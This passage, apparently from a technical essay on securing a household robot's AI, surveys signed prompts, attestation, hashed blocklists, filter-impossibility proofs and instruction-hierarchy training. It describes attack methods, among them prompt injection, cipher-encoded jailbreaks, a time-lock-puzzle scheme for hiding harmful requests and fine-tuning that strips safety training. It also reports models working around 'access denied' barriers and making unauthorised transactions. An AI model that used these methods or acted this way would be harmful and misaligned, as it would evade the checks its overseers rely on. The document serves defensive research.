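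Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, solved the reuse problem by generating new secret tags for every request with a keyed hash, which only the holder of a secret key can compute. One tag surrounds the user's instruction and another surrounds outside material such as a web page. The model has to put its answer to the user inside a third tag and anything else inside a fourth, and a simple program releases only the text inside the third. Wang and colleagues tested this against attackers who knew how the defence worked but not the tags. On GPT-3.5, none of the attacks succeeded. On Llama 3 8B, which is about the size of the robot's model, 26% to 34% of attacks succeeded in the main benchmark, compared with 60% to 98% without the defence. They succeeded even though the tags stayed secret, because the smaller model sometimes put its answer to the attacker's instruction inside the tag for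 the user's answer. The defence also lowered the quality of ordinary answers, as scored by GPT-3.5, from 8.3 to 6.7 out of 10 on Llama and from 7.9 to 6.9 on GPT-3.5.

Peh's scheme uses real signatures. The application wraps each piece of the prompt in a "fence", which labels the piece as an instruction or content and records how far to trust it. The application then hashes the piece with these labels and signs the hash. A gateway checks every signature before the model runs and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. When Peh inserted a fake fence marked "trusted" into a review, the gateway rejected the prompt.

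Peh then repeated the 300 restaurant-review attacks with fences in place and instructions to obey only the trusted ones, and none succeeded. The attacks failed because the models followed those instructions. Each malicious review sat inside a correctly signed fence marked "untrusted", so the gateway's signature check gave no grounds for rejecting it. The signatures guarantee only that nobody has forged a label. Peh calls the result a proof of concept, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence.

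A stronger approach makes the decision outside the model. *Encrypted Prompt* (2025) attaches a list of permissions to the user's prompt, and the surrounding system executes a tool call only if the list allows it. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) applies this principle to signed instructions. An ordinary program, the gate, separates the signed part of a request from the rest, and only the signed part can authorise an action. The paper proves that an attacker who controls the unsigned text can't get an unauthorised action past the gate without forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. A web page could still cause the robot's model to issue a door-lock command, but the gate would block it.

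This guarantee doesn't cover actions that the signed text permits. If the household has authorised the robot to open the door for deliveries, an injected message can still trick it into opening the door at the wrong moment. *Encrypted Prompt* acknowledges the same limit. The scheme is also inconvenient, because a spoken request has no signature and family members would have to confirm each sensitive request through something that can sign, such as a phone app.

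Tiwari's project proposal, *Policy-based Access to Powerful Models*, would apply a policy to the queries themselves. A model in isolated hardware would answer a query only if it came with a special kind of signature. A user's key could produce this signature only for messages that satisfy a policy set in advance. This would bind insiders as well as customers, because the rule would no longer depend on a server that staff can reconfigure. However, the policy has to be something a program can evaluate, such as a 500-character limit, so a ban on anything that could hurt someone would be hard to express. Tiwari names the limited range of such policies as a risk.

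Models that work as agents also write prompts themselves, and the factory can't hash these in advance. The robot's model might, for example, ask a second model to search the web. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), each new prompt contains the signature of the prompt that led to it, along with the full details of the original. A new prompt can narrow the permissions it inherits but can't widen them, and the system limits how long the chain can grow. These rules are exact, but the design relies on a model to judge whether a later prompt still serves the original purpose. That model scores how far the meaning has drifted, and an attacker may be able to fool it.

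### Proving which prompt ran

A check inside the robot protects the household only if the household trusts the robot's software. Someone who uses a model over the internet has even less evidence of which prompt is running, since the company could claim to run one prompt but run another. An attestation can connect a particular answer to a particular prompt.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the person checking an answer first sends a random number. The protected environment includes it in the signed record of the prompt, model, inputs and output, so that nobody can pass off an old record as a new one. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret can publish a hash of it in advance, and outsiders can check the record against that hash. In one of the paper's three test applications, producing the signed record added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. The increase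 fell to 0.005% or less when the hardware certified a signing key once and the software used that key for each answer.

A signed answer proves much less if the signer has access only to what enters and leaves the service. *AEX* (2026) adds such signatures to existing model services. They show that a given output belongs to a given request, but according to the paper, they don't prove "that no hidden prompt exists". The company could insert extra instructions after the request arrives. To rule this out, the attestation has to cover the program that assembles the model's whole input.

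Even then, someone has to read that program, because attestation identifies the code that ran without showing that the code is harmless (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). A program could correctly record the hash of the approved prompt and then add more instructions below the prompt. Outsiders can rule this out only if an auditor has examined the source code and anyone can rebuild the exact same program from it.

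### The Grok incidents

Two episodes at xAI show which failures a prompt check would catch. The first was the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. xAI said in a statement that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Besides the new checks on staff, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, which reproduces the statement. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised modification.

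A hash check would have stopped this edit if the person who made it could not change the stored hash or the checking program. But refusing the edited prompt would also have taken Grok offline, so a sensible design would keep a copy of the last approved prompt and return to it automatically.

The July episode was different because the company's own update caused it. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that feeds into Grok unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The lines that xAI blamed included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reply to a post "just like a human". xAI said these lines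 led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to echo the extremist views in the posts it was answering.

A hash check on only the main prompt file would have missed this if the updated code added the old lines afterwards. A check on all the instructions in their final form would have flagged the change, unless xAI's release process automatically approved whatever the new code produced. With a separate approval step, a person would at least have seen the extra lines, but might well have let them through, since they look fairly harmless and xAI had to run experiments to work out which ones were responsible. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". If so, a reviewer can't reliably predict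 a prompt's effects by reading it, and the company would have to test the prompt on the model before approving its hash.

Publishing the prompts didn't expose the problem either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. The company updated that collection by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the updates. An attestation would be stronger, because users could compare the published text with a signed record of what Grok had received. However, xAI publishes the prompts as Jinja templates, whose blanks a program fills in later, so the hash of a published file would not match the hash of the finished prompt. xAI would have to attest the template and the inserted values separately, or publish the finished text.

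## Forbidding prompts with a stored list of hashes

An allowlist controls the robot's standing instructions, but not what people ask it to do. Suppose the maker finds 1,000 messages that get the model to unlock the door for a stranger or explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. The maker could put these messages on a blocklist and have every robot refuse them. If the list were stored in plain text, anyone who took a robot apart could copy a collection of working attacks. If the maker stores only hashes, that person gets 32,000 bytes that look random, and the robot can still recognise a banned message by hashing it and looking for the result on the list.

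The blocklist would go on the robot's disk and its hash in the fuses, as with an allowlist of approved prompts. The robot also has to refuse to run if the blocklist is missing or altered, because a robot that lost its blocklist would accept every prompt. Losing an allowlist would instead make it reject every prompt.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, came with such a list. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found that it contained the hashes of 1,170 words that Copilot would neither respond to nor generate. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". Dolan-Gavitt called it "not a very sophisticated approach".

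### Paraphrases

Changing a single letter of a banned message gets it past the list. The maker can deal with the simplest changes by converting every message to lower case and removing the punctuation before hashing it. Rewording is much harder to handle. If a banned request has 20 words, and an attacker can choose among three interchangeable words in each position, the number of versions is:

3^20 = 3,486,784,401

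The hashes of all 3.5 billion versions would take up 112 gigabytes, seven times as much space as the robot's model. With four choices in each position, there would be 1.1 trillion versions and the hashes would take up 35 terabytes. These figures cover only one request and leave out misspellings, translations and changes in word order.

An attacker can also add words before or after a banned request. To catch a banned 20-word request inside a longer message, the robot could hash every run of 20 consecutive words. A 300-word message would need 281 hashes, which take almost no time to compute. But if the attacker puts one extra word in the middle of the request, none of the runs will match the stored hash.

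Banning single words, as Copilot did, is harder to get around but blocks many harmless messages. A robot that refused every message containing "unlock" would refuse to unlock the door for someone whose hands were full. The robot would also miss what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts, where an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers.

### Guessing what is on the list

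An attacker with a copy of the list can guess its entries the way thieves guess passwords from stolen hashes. Banned requests are in ordinary language, so many are guessable. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second gets through a trillion phrases in about 17 minutes. Copilot's list was even easier to crack because its entries were single words. At the same speed, hashing a dictionary of 500,000 words takes half a millisecond.

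One defence is a *salt*, which is extra text that the list's author adds to an entry before hashing it. The salt doesn't have to be secret. Without salts, an attacker can hash a trillion phrases once, save the results and use them against any list. If every entry has a different salt, the saved results are useless and the attacker has to repeat the trillion guesses for each entry. For 1,000 entries, this increases the time from 17 minutes to about 12 days.

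Another defence is a slow hash, which is designed to take a lot of time and memory to compute. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) combines the two defences in a test of whether AI models know dangerous facts. Experts write questions on a subject such as bioterrorism and hash the answers, using each question as the salt. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. The auditor publishes a question with its hashed answer only if enough experts have answered it and their hashes match. Developers can then hash their own model's answer to check whether it is right, and the auditor never learns the answers.

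With the settings Bricman suggests for a hash function called argon2id, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. This makes guessing far slower:

| What the attacker tries | Fast hash (a billion a second) | Slow hash (one a minute on one core) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 dictionary words | 0.0005 seconds | 347 days |
| 3.5 billion versions of one request | 3.5 seconds | 6,600 years |
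| 1 trillion phrases | 17 minutes | 1.9 million years |

Single words remain easy to guess, since an attacker with 10,000 cores would get through the dictionary in 50 minutes.

The robot would have to use the slow hash as well. A developer who checks an answer in a hashmark knows which question it belongs to, and therefore which salt to use. But a message sent to the robot could match any of its 1,000 entries. If each entry has its own salt, the robot has to hash the message 1,000 times, which takes nearly 17 hours. With one salt for the whole list, it needs only a minute, but that is still too long to wait for an answer, and each of the attacker's guesses then tests all 1,000 entries at once.

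Bricman acknowledges several weaknesses in the protocol. Answers have to be unambiguous, because a slightly different wording has a different hash. They also have to be obscure, because anyone can crack a yes-or-no answer in two attempts. An attacker can use a language model to try the most likely guesses first, and the protocol limits this only with salts and slow hashing. Published questions may draw attention to dangerous subjects. A model may also withhold correct answers, or a developer may lie about the score. A blocklist needs unambiguous and obscure entries too, but people can word a banned request in many ways, and its subject is often easy to guess.

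### Matching near-copies

Similarity hashes give similar inputs similar fingerprints, so the robot could use them to block any message close to a banned one. Much of the published research concerns images. Apple designed a similarity hash called NeuralHash to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people upload to iCloud. A neural network turns each photo into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The software then records one bit for each of 96 dividing planes, depending on which side of the plane the point is on. A slightly altered photo should land on the same side of most planes as the original.

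Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photos with a database of known abuse images and found three false matches. To allow for such errors, Apple designed the system so that its servers could not read any matches until an account had passed a threshold, initially about 30. Staff would then look at the images before taking action. The robot can't wait for 30 matches, because it has to accept or refuse each message as it arrives.

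The plan also addressed the problem that users can't see what a secret blocklist bans. Apple would use a hash only if two child-safety organisations under different governments had both supplied it. It would also publish a hash of the whole list, so that users could confirm they had the same list as everyone else. A robot maker could adopt similar rules, which would make it harder to secretly ban political words like those on Copilot's list.

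NeuralHash did badly against deliberate attacks. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac and used its neural network to work out which pixels to adjust. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 test images while leaving the pictures looking almost identical. For 91% of images, they could also make the hash match one on a stand-in blocklist of dog photos. Someone could use this second attack to frame an innocent person, and an equivalent attack on the robot would make it refuse harmless messages.

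Hiding the network would not prevent evasion. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, evaded detection without access to its weights by blending a little of another picture into each image (5% was enough in one example). Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five other similarity hashes and altered more than 99.9% of images so that they escaped detection. Accepting looser matches would make this harder, but they estimate that it would probably flag more than a billion images a day on messaging services.

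Similarity hashes also reveal more about the original content than ordinary hashes do. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess an image's category from its NeuralHash alone. It picked the right category out of 85 for 8.8% of images, compared with 1.2% by chance. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports the first attacks that produce an approximate image from its NeuralHash or its PDQ hash, a similar kind made by Facebook. Hashing a similarity hash with SHA-256 would hide it, but the robot could then recognise only messages with exactly the same similarity hash.

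*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes text fingerprints that would let a company's separate AI services share attack warnings without sharing users' prompts. The software removes personal details from a prompt, and a language model converts the rest into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Each positive number becomes a 1 and the others become 0. To protect privacy, the software then flips bits at random, about 12% of them at the main setting. Two prompts match if their fingerprints differ in few enough bits.

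Gill and colleagues tested this on attacks that GPT-4o had paraphrased. BinaryShield recognised 95% of them, while SimHash, an older method that depends more on the wording, recognised 80%. About 8% of BinaryShield's matches were false. Because half of the test pairs were unrelated prompts, that is roughly one false match for every 12 unrelated pairs. If the robot compared each message with 50 banned prompts at that setting, and the errors were independent, about 99% of harmless messages would match at least one. A stricter setting would produce fewer false matches but miss more paraphrases.

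BinaryShield is better suited to its intended job of searching old logs for attacks, because an analyst can discard the false matches. The test may still be too favourable, since GPT-4o's output was not designed to evade the fingerprints. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

### DNA screening

Hashed blocklists work better for DNA. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, and someone could order parts of a dangerous virus from them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which checks orders against hashes of hazardous sequences. The software cuts each order into overlapping pieces of 30 or 42 letters. It also translates the DNA into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and cuts these into pieces of 20. It then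 hashes every piece and looks for exact matches.

An attacker could alter a sequence, much as someone might reword a prompt. But the altered DNA still has to make a protein that works, which limits the useful changes. SecureDNA's designers predict some of these variants from the protein's structure and from related sequences, and store their hashes along with those of the original sequences. They leave out any piece that also occurs in harmless genes.

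SecureDNA also checks for sequences disguised by swapping letters. Someone with a desktop DNA printer could switch the bottles for A and C, then swap those letters in the sequence they enter, so that the machine makes the original sequence. The software therefore checks rearrangements of the four letters, of which there are only 24. There is no such short list of disguises for a prompt, because a language model can follow a request in another language or in a code that the user has just made up.

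When Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of real orders, it would have refused 0.41% of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. This test measured false alarms, not how many disguised hazards would get through.

The list of hazards needs protection from guessing too. There are 4^30, or about 10^18, possible sequences of 30 letters. A thousand computers that each computed a billion hashes a second would try them all in two weeks. SecureDNA prevents this with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The company that received the order disguises each piece with a random value and sends it to a group of key servers. The servers apply the key to the disguised piece, and the company then removes the random value. The servers limit how many hashes they compute, so nobody can make guesses in bulk. No server holds the whole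 key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can compute a hash together, but the operators of two servers would learn nothing about the key by colluding.

The same method could keep the robot's blocklist secret, but the robot would have to contact the servers for every message and would still miss paraphrases. A locked robot would have one advantage over DNA screening, because its verified start-up would prevent its owner from removing the check. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a DNA company can skip the screening unless its machines have a hardware lock.

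### Why no fast filter can catch everything

Better matching won't solve the problem in every case. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for some models, no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorem covers every kind of filter, from a hashed blocklist to a second language model, under these conditions:

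- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its weights.
- Harmless users write a wide variety of prompts, and the filter lets nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve.

To make a time-lock puzzle, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is:

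r^(2^t) mod n

This means starting with *r*, squaring *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without *p* and *q*, there is no known way to skip steps or share them among several computers. The creator, who knows *p* and *q*, can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, take *n* = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 1,000,000. The direct method takes a million squarings. Someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can work out that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 4 × 10. The solution is therefore 2^16 mod 55 = 31, which takes only four squarings to compute. In practice *n* has hundreds of digits, so nobody can find its factors.

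The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key. They encode the puzzle and the encrypted request so that together they look like random bits.
2. They run a language model that writes harmless prompts, but use these bits in place of its random draws. The result is an ordinary prompt, perhaps about watering houseplants.
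3. The filter lets the prompt through, because it would have to solve the puzzle to distinguish the hidden bits from real random draws.
4. The target model works out which bits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The attacker and the target model don't need to share a secret, and the filter's designer can know exactly how the attack works.

The argument's weak point is that Ball and colleagues built the target model to look for hidden puzzles. Their theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that the robot has one. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they admitted that the model's behaviour was contrived, but argued that attacks on computer systems have often started as theoretical oddities. Ordinary models can already decode simple ciphers, which gives attackers a cruder version of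 the same trick. When Ball and colleagues put known jailbreaks into a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, the share that got past a filter called Llama Guard rose from 34% to 88%.

A more powerful filter would not always help. The 2025 version includes two theorems about filters that can run for longer than the model but can't break standard encryption. The model shares a secret key with the attacker in the first theorem, and has a public key that anyone can use to hide a request in the second. Both need a model built to cooperate with attackers, so for the robot they mainly matter if an insider has tampered with the weights. Ball and colleagues also extend their main result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, if the hidden message can survive the edits.

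A filter on the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. In this proof, the model hides a puzzle in its answer, and recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. This limit matters when harm is hard to judge, as with a long business plan that subtly recommends turning away certain customers. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A program can easily detect an unlock command from the robot's model, but may be unable to judge whether the person outside is a stranger.

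These theorems still allow filters that stop less capable attackers. A blocklist would stop a teenager who pastes in a well-known jailbreak from a website, until they think to change a word. The main theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that has the model's weights and as much computing power as the model, but running one could double the robot's computation for every message.

### Blocklist or allowlist for the robot

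The maker should use an allowlist for the system prompt, since the maker writes these prompts itself and loses little by restricting them. An allowlist also leaves almost no room for hidden messages. If the robot accepts 1,024 system prompts, an attacker who chooses among them can convey only 10 bits, far too few for a time-lock puzzle. The main theorem therefore doesn't apply to this part of the input.

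An allowlist is too restrictive for user text. A blocklist of ordinary fast hashes would catch exact copies of known attacks with almost no computation. The maker should assume that attackers will work out much of the list, and should not rely on it to keep the front door locked. A separate check on the door-lock command would work however the user worded the request.

A blocklist is much more reliable for withdrawing a system prompt that the maker has already approved. If the maker signs a prompt and later finds that it lets children into the medicine cabinet, it can add the prompt's hash to a signed blocklist. This works as long as nobody can restore an older copy of the list. An attacker could get the prompt past the blocklist by changing a word, but the robot would still reject it because the maker's signature would no longer match the text.

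## Whether the model obeys the approved prompt

A hash check guarantees which instructions the robot's model receives, but the model can still fail to follow them. Suppose a stranger at the front door claims to be the new lodger and asks the robot to let them in. The model's answer depends on both the system prompt and the stranger's words, and nothing in the software forces it to give the prompt more weight.

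Developers train models to follow the system prompt when other instructions conflict with it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were easy to attack because they often gave a system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. They proposed ranking the sources of instructions and training models to ignore any instruction that conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. The system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above web pages and other material the model reads.

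### Conflicts with the user

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested how well 32 model configurations keep to this ranking. In some of their tests, the system prompt sets a rule and the user tries to get the model to break it. For example, the prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". In the others, the user sets an ordinary task, and an instruction hidden in an email, web page or other tool result tries to change what the model does. There were 2,323 conflicts in all, and each model faced every one five times. The scores give equal weight to each type of rule:

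| Model | Kept to the system prompt against the user | Resisted instructions in tool results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On similar tasks without a conflict, the models averaged 96.6% and 98.3%, so most of the failures came from the conflicts themselves.

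The robot's maker must be able to copy the model's weights onto the device. Models with openly available weights averaged 78.6% against users and 55.5% against tool results, compared with 88.7% and 79.3% for closed models. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, did much better than the open-model average, but it has almost four times as many weights as the robot's model.

Results for a model of the robot's size are worse. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers eight models and conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some the user, and some neither. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. The researchers could tell from its internal numbers which instruction it would follow, and by adjusting those numbers they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. They tried this on only one model and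 four conflicts, and a model might follow a rule about the front door more reliably than one about formatting. Still, if the robot's model behaved like Llama, most users could override the instructions protected by the hash check just by asking.

The wording of a rule greatly affects how often models obey it. McCauley and colleagues found that models kept to a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but to a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Average compliance with the system prompt rose from 78.3% with a plainly stated rule to 93.2% with a version that told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The score fell to 85.0% with a third version that also required a scripted refusal, partly because a model had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule. If the robot's fuses hold the hash of a single prompt, the maker can't improve the wording later, so it should test several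 versions on the actual model before burning the hash.

A good prompt can also compensate for weaknesses in a model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to be more careful, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt than with no system prompt. The approved prompt is therefore worth protecting, but even the better-trained model sometimes made unauthorised transactions when given the policy.

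### Repeated attacks

On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. It resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. These are averages per attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

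1 − (1 − p)^n

For hidden instructions, *p* is 0.21%, so a thousand attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. An attacker could also show many robots the same malicious web page. If 100,000 robots read it and their models were as resistant as GPT-6 Astra, about 210 would follow its instructions. By comparison, finding a second prompt with the approved hash would take about 2^256 attempts.

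Some attacks and settings are much more dangerous than average. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged across the harmful behaviours tested, was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score against tool results in *IH-Benchmark*, did much worse in some other tests. According to VentureBeat's account of the model's system card, an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

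If those attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given a 95% chance of at least one success within 15 tries. The slower rise suggests that the model was vulnerable in some scenarios and much more resistant in others. A maker therefore can't rely on a published average and has to test the robot with its own prompt, tools and browser.

A model can resist hidden instructions and still carry out a harmful request from its own user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but that when working as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. The robot's prompt would have to state which household requests to refuse, since a model that follows the ranking correctly will otherwise do what the household asks.

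A model can also get around a restriction when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces where they ran into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but a robot that can't find a bandage might also look for a way around the rule about the medicine cabinet.

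### Training for obedience

More training on conflicts improves these scores. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and kept generating new attacks against it during training. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. A model can score well in this kind of training by refusing everything, so the researchers also checked for unnecessary refusals, which became rarer on their own test.

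The gains were uneven. According to OpenAI's figures for the same model, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system prompt and a developer's instructions. The model also became slightly less appealing to talk to, as its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%.

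Training examples are easy to produce when a program can work out the right answer. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that starts with two instructions for processing a text. For example, the system prompt might require the text in capitals while the user asks for it backwards. One short program produces the capitalised text, another produces the reversed text, and training teaches the model to prefer the first. A robot maker could do the same with door-lock commands, where a program can determine which command the prompt allows.

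This training makes a model more likely to obey whatever system prompt it gets. Researchers have also trained models to respond to a particular signal, which a device could supply every time.

### A secret phrase

One such signal is a secret phrase that the model has learned to associate with safe answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Earlier research had shown that a customer could undo the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The defence works as follows:

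1. The company generates a phrase of 150 random tokens and keeps it secret.
2. It prepares a few safety examples, each containing a harmful question and a refusal, and puts the phrase at the start of the system prompt in each.
3. It adds these to the customer's examples, which don't contain the phrase, and fine-tunes the model on all of them.
4. When people use the model, the company adds the phrase to the start of every system prompt.

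Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise this sum:

−Σ log P(a | s, u) − Σ log P(a | k + s, u)

Here *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's text, *a* is the answer and *k* is the secret phrase. The first sum covers the customer's examples and the second covers the safety examples. If the customer includes harmful questions with harmful answers, the phrase is the clearest difference between those examples and the ones with refusals. The model therefore learns to refuse when the phrase is present.

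Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful examples and only 11 safety examples. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer to a harmful question contained none of a list of refusal phrases:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Harmful examples and ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
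| Harmful examples and safety examples with the phrase | 3.6% | 14.9% |

When the researchers used the protected Llama model without the phrase, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the phrase to the model trained on ordinary safety examples had almost no effect, so the protection came from the training. The protection also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. For a model that a customer was training to summarise conversations, the phrase cut the attack success rate from 72.0% to 10.6%.

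This fits well with a hash check, because the protection fails if anyone leaves out the phrase. The robot's maker could include the phrase in the approved prompt, and the device would not run without it. The approved prompt could also serve as the phrase. When Wang and colleagues used readable system prompts instead of random tokens, the attack success rates were 7.3% and 7.6%, still far below the 34.9% for ordinary safety examples.

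Unlike the rest of the prompt, a random phrase would have to stay secret. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes 15 bits and the 150-token phrase takes 2,250 bits, slightly more than the robot's entire write-once memory. The maker could instead store a 256-bit random number and have the robot generate the phrase from it. But every robot with the same weights would need the same phrase, so an owner who extracted it from one robot would know it for all of them.

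Someone who can only talk to the robot gains little from a leaked phrase, because typing it would only make the model more likely to refuse. But someone who can train the model could put the phrase in front of harmful questions paired with harmful answers, teaching the model to comply when the phrase is present. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens because customers might guess a readable prompt and train the model this way.

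Fine-tuning the model again is safe only if the company controls the process and adds its safety examples each time. The defence assumes that customers upload data and never handle the weights. An owner who copied the weights off the robot could retrain the model without the safety examples and run it without the phrase, so the device would also need a lock on the weights.

### Control tokens

Another method labels good and bad text during the model's original training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this on small language models with 124 million weights. In one experiment, they took 1.95 million documents and used an automatic classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, such as insults and threats. They then put a special token before each sentence, labelling it "good" or "bad". The model learned to predict the labels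 as well as the sentences, by maximising:

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where each *x* is a sentence and *c* is its label. To get the model to write, the researchers gave it the "good" token and let it continue. Across 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. The labelled model also held up better when the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke toxic answers.

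Korbak and colleagues also tried removing the toxic documents from the training data. Labelling those documents instead gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability, because the model could learn from toxic text without imitating it. But the labels worked much less well when added only in later fine-tuning. A robot maker that starts with someone else's finished model would therefore lose much of the benefit.

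*How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about this research, discusses how to enforce the labels while the model is writing. Before each new sentence, the software sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero and scales up the others:

P′(t) = P(t) / (1 − P(bad))

Suppose the model gives "bad" a probability of 20% and "good" a probability of 80%. Banning "bad" raises the probability of "good" to 100%, and the model writes a sentence to match. The post suggests recording the original 20% as a warning, since a sudden rise could mean a jailbreak is working. It also proposes separate labels for behaviours such as deceit, crime and anger, so an operator could ban different ones in different settings.

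For the robot, this has two advantages over a secret phrase. The labels don't have to be secret, provided the software removes them from anything the user types. The device also enforces the ban at every sentence, while a phrase at the start of the prompt has to influence everything that follows. The list of banned tokens takes only a few bytes, and the start-up check could cover both the list and the software that picks each token.

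However, the ban applies only to the label, not to the words that follow it. If a stranger convinces the model that unlocking the door would be kind, the model may label the unlock command "good", and the software will let it through. The post acknowledges that deliberate, skilled jailbreaks would be hard to stop, because the model is classifying its own text and classifiers are easy to fool. Developers also have to decide in advance which behaviours to label. This is fairly easy for toxic language, since a lightweight classifier can recognise much of it from a single sentence. It is harder for opening the door, because whether the robot should do so depends on who is outside. Korbak and colleagues' models were also about 65 times smaller than the robot's.

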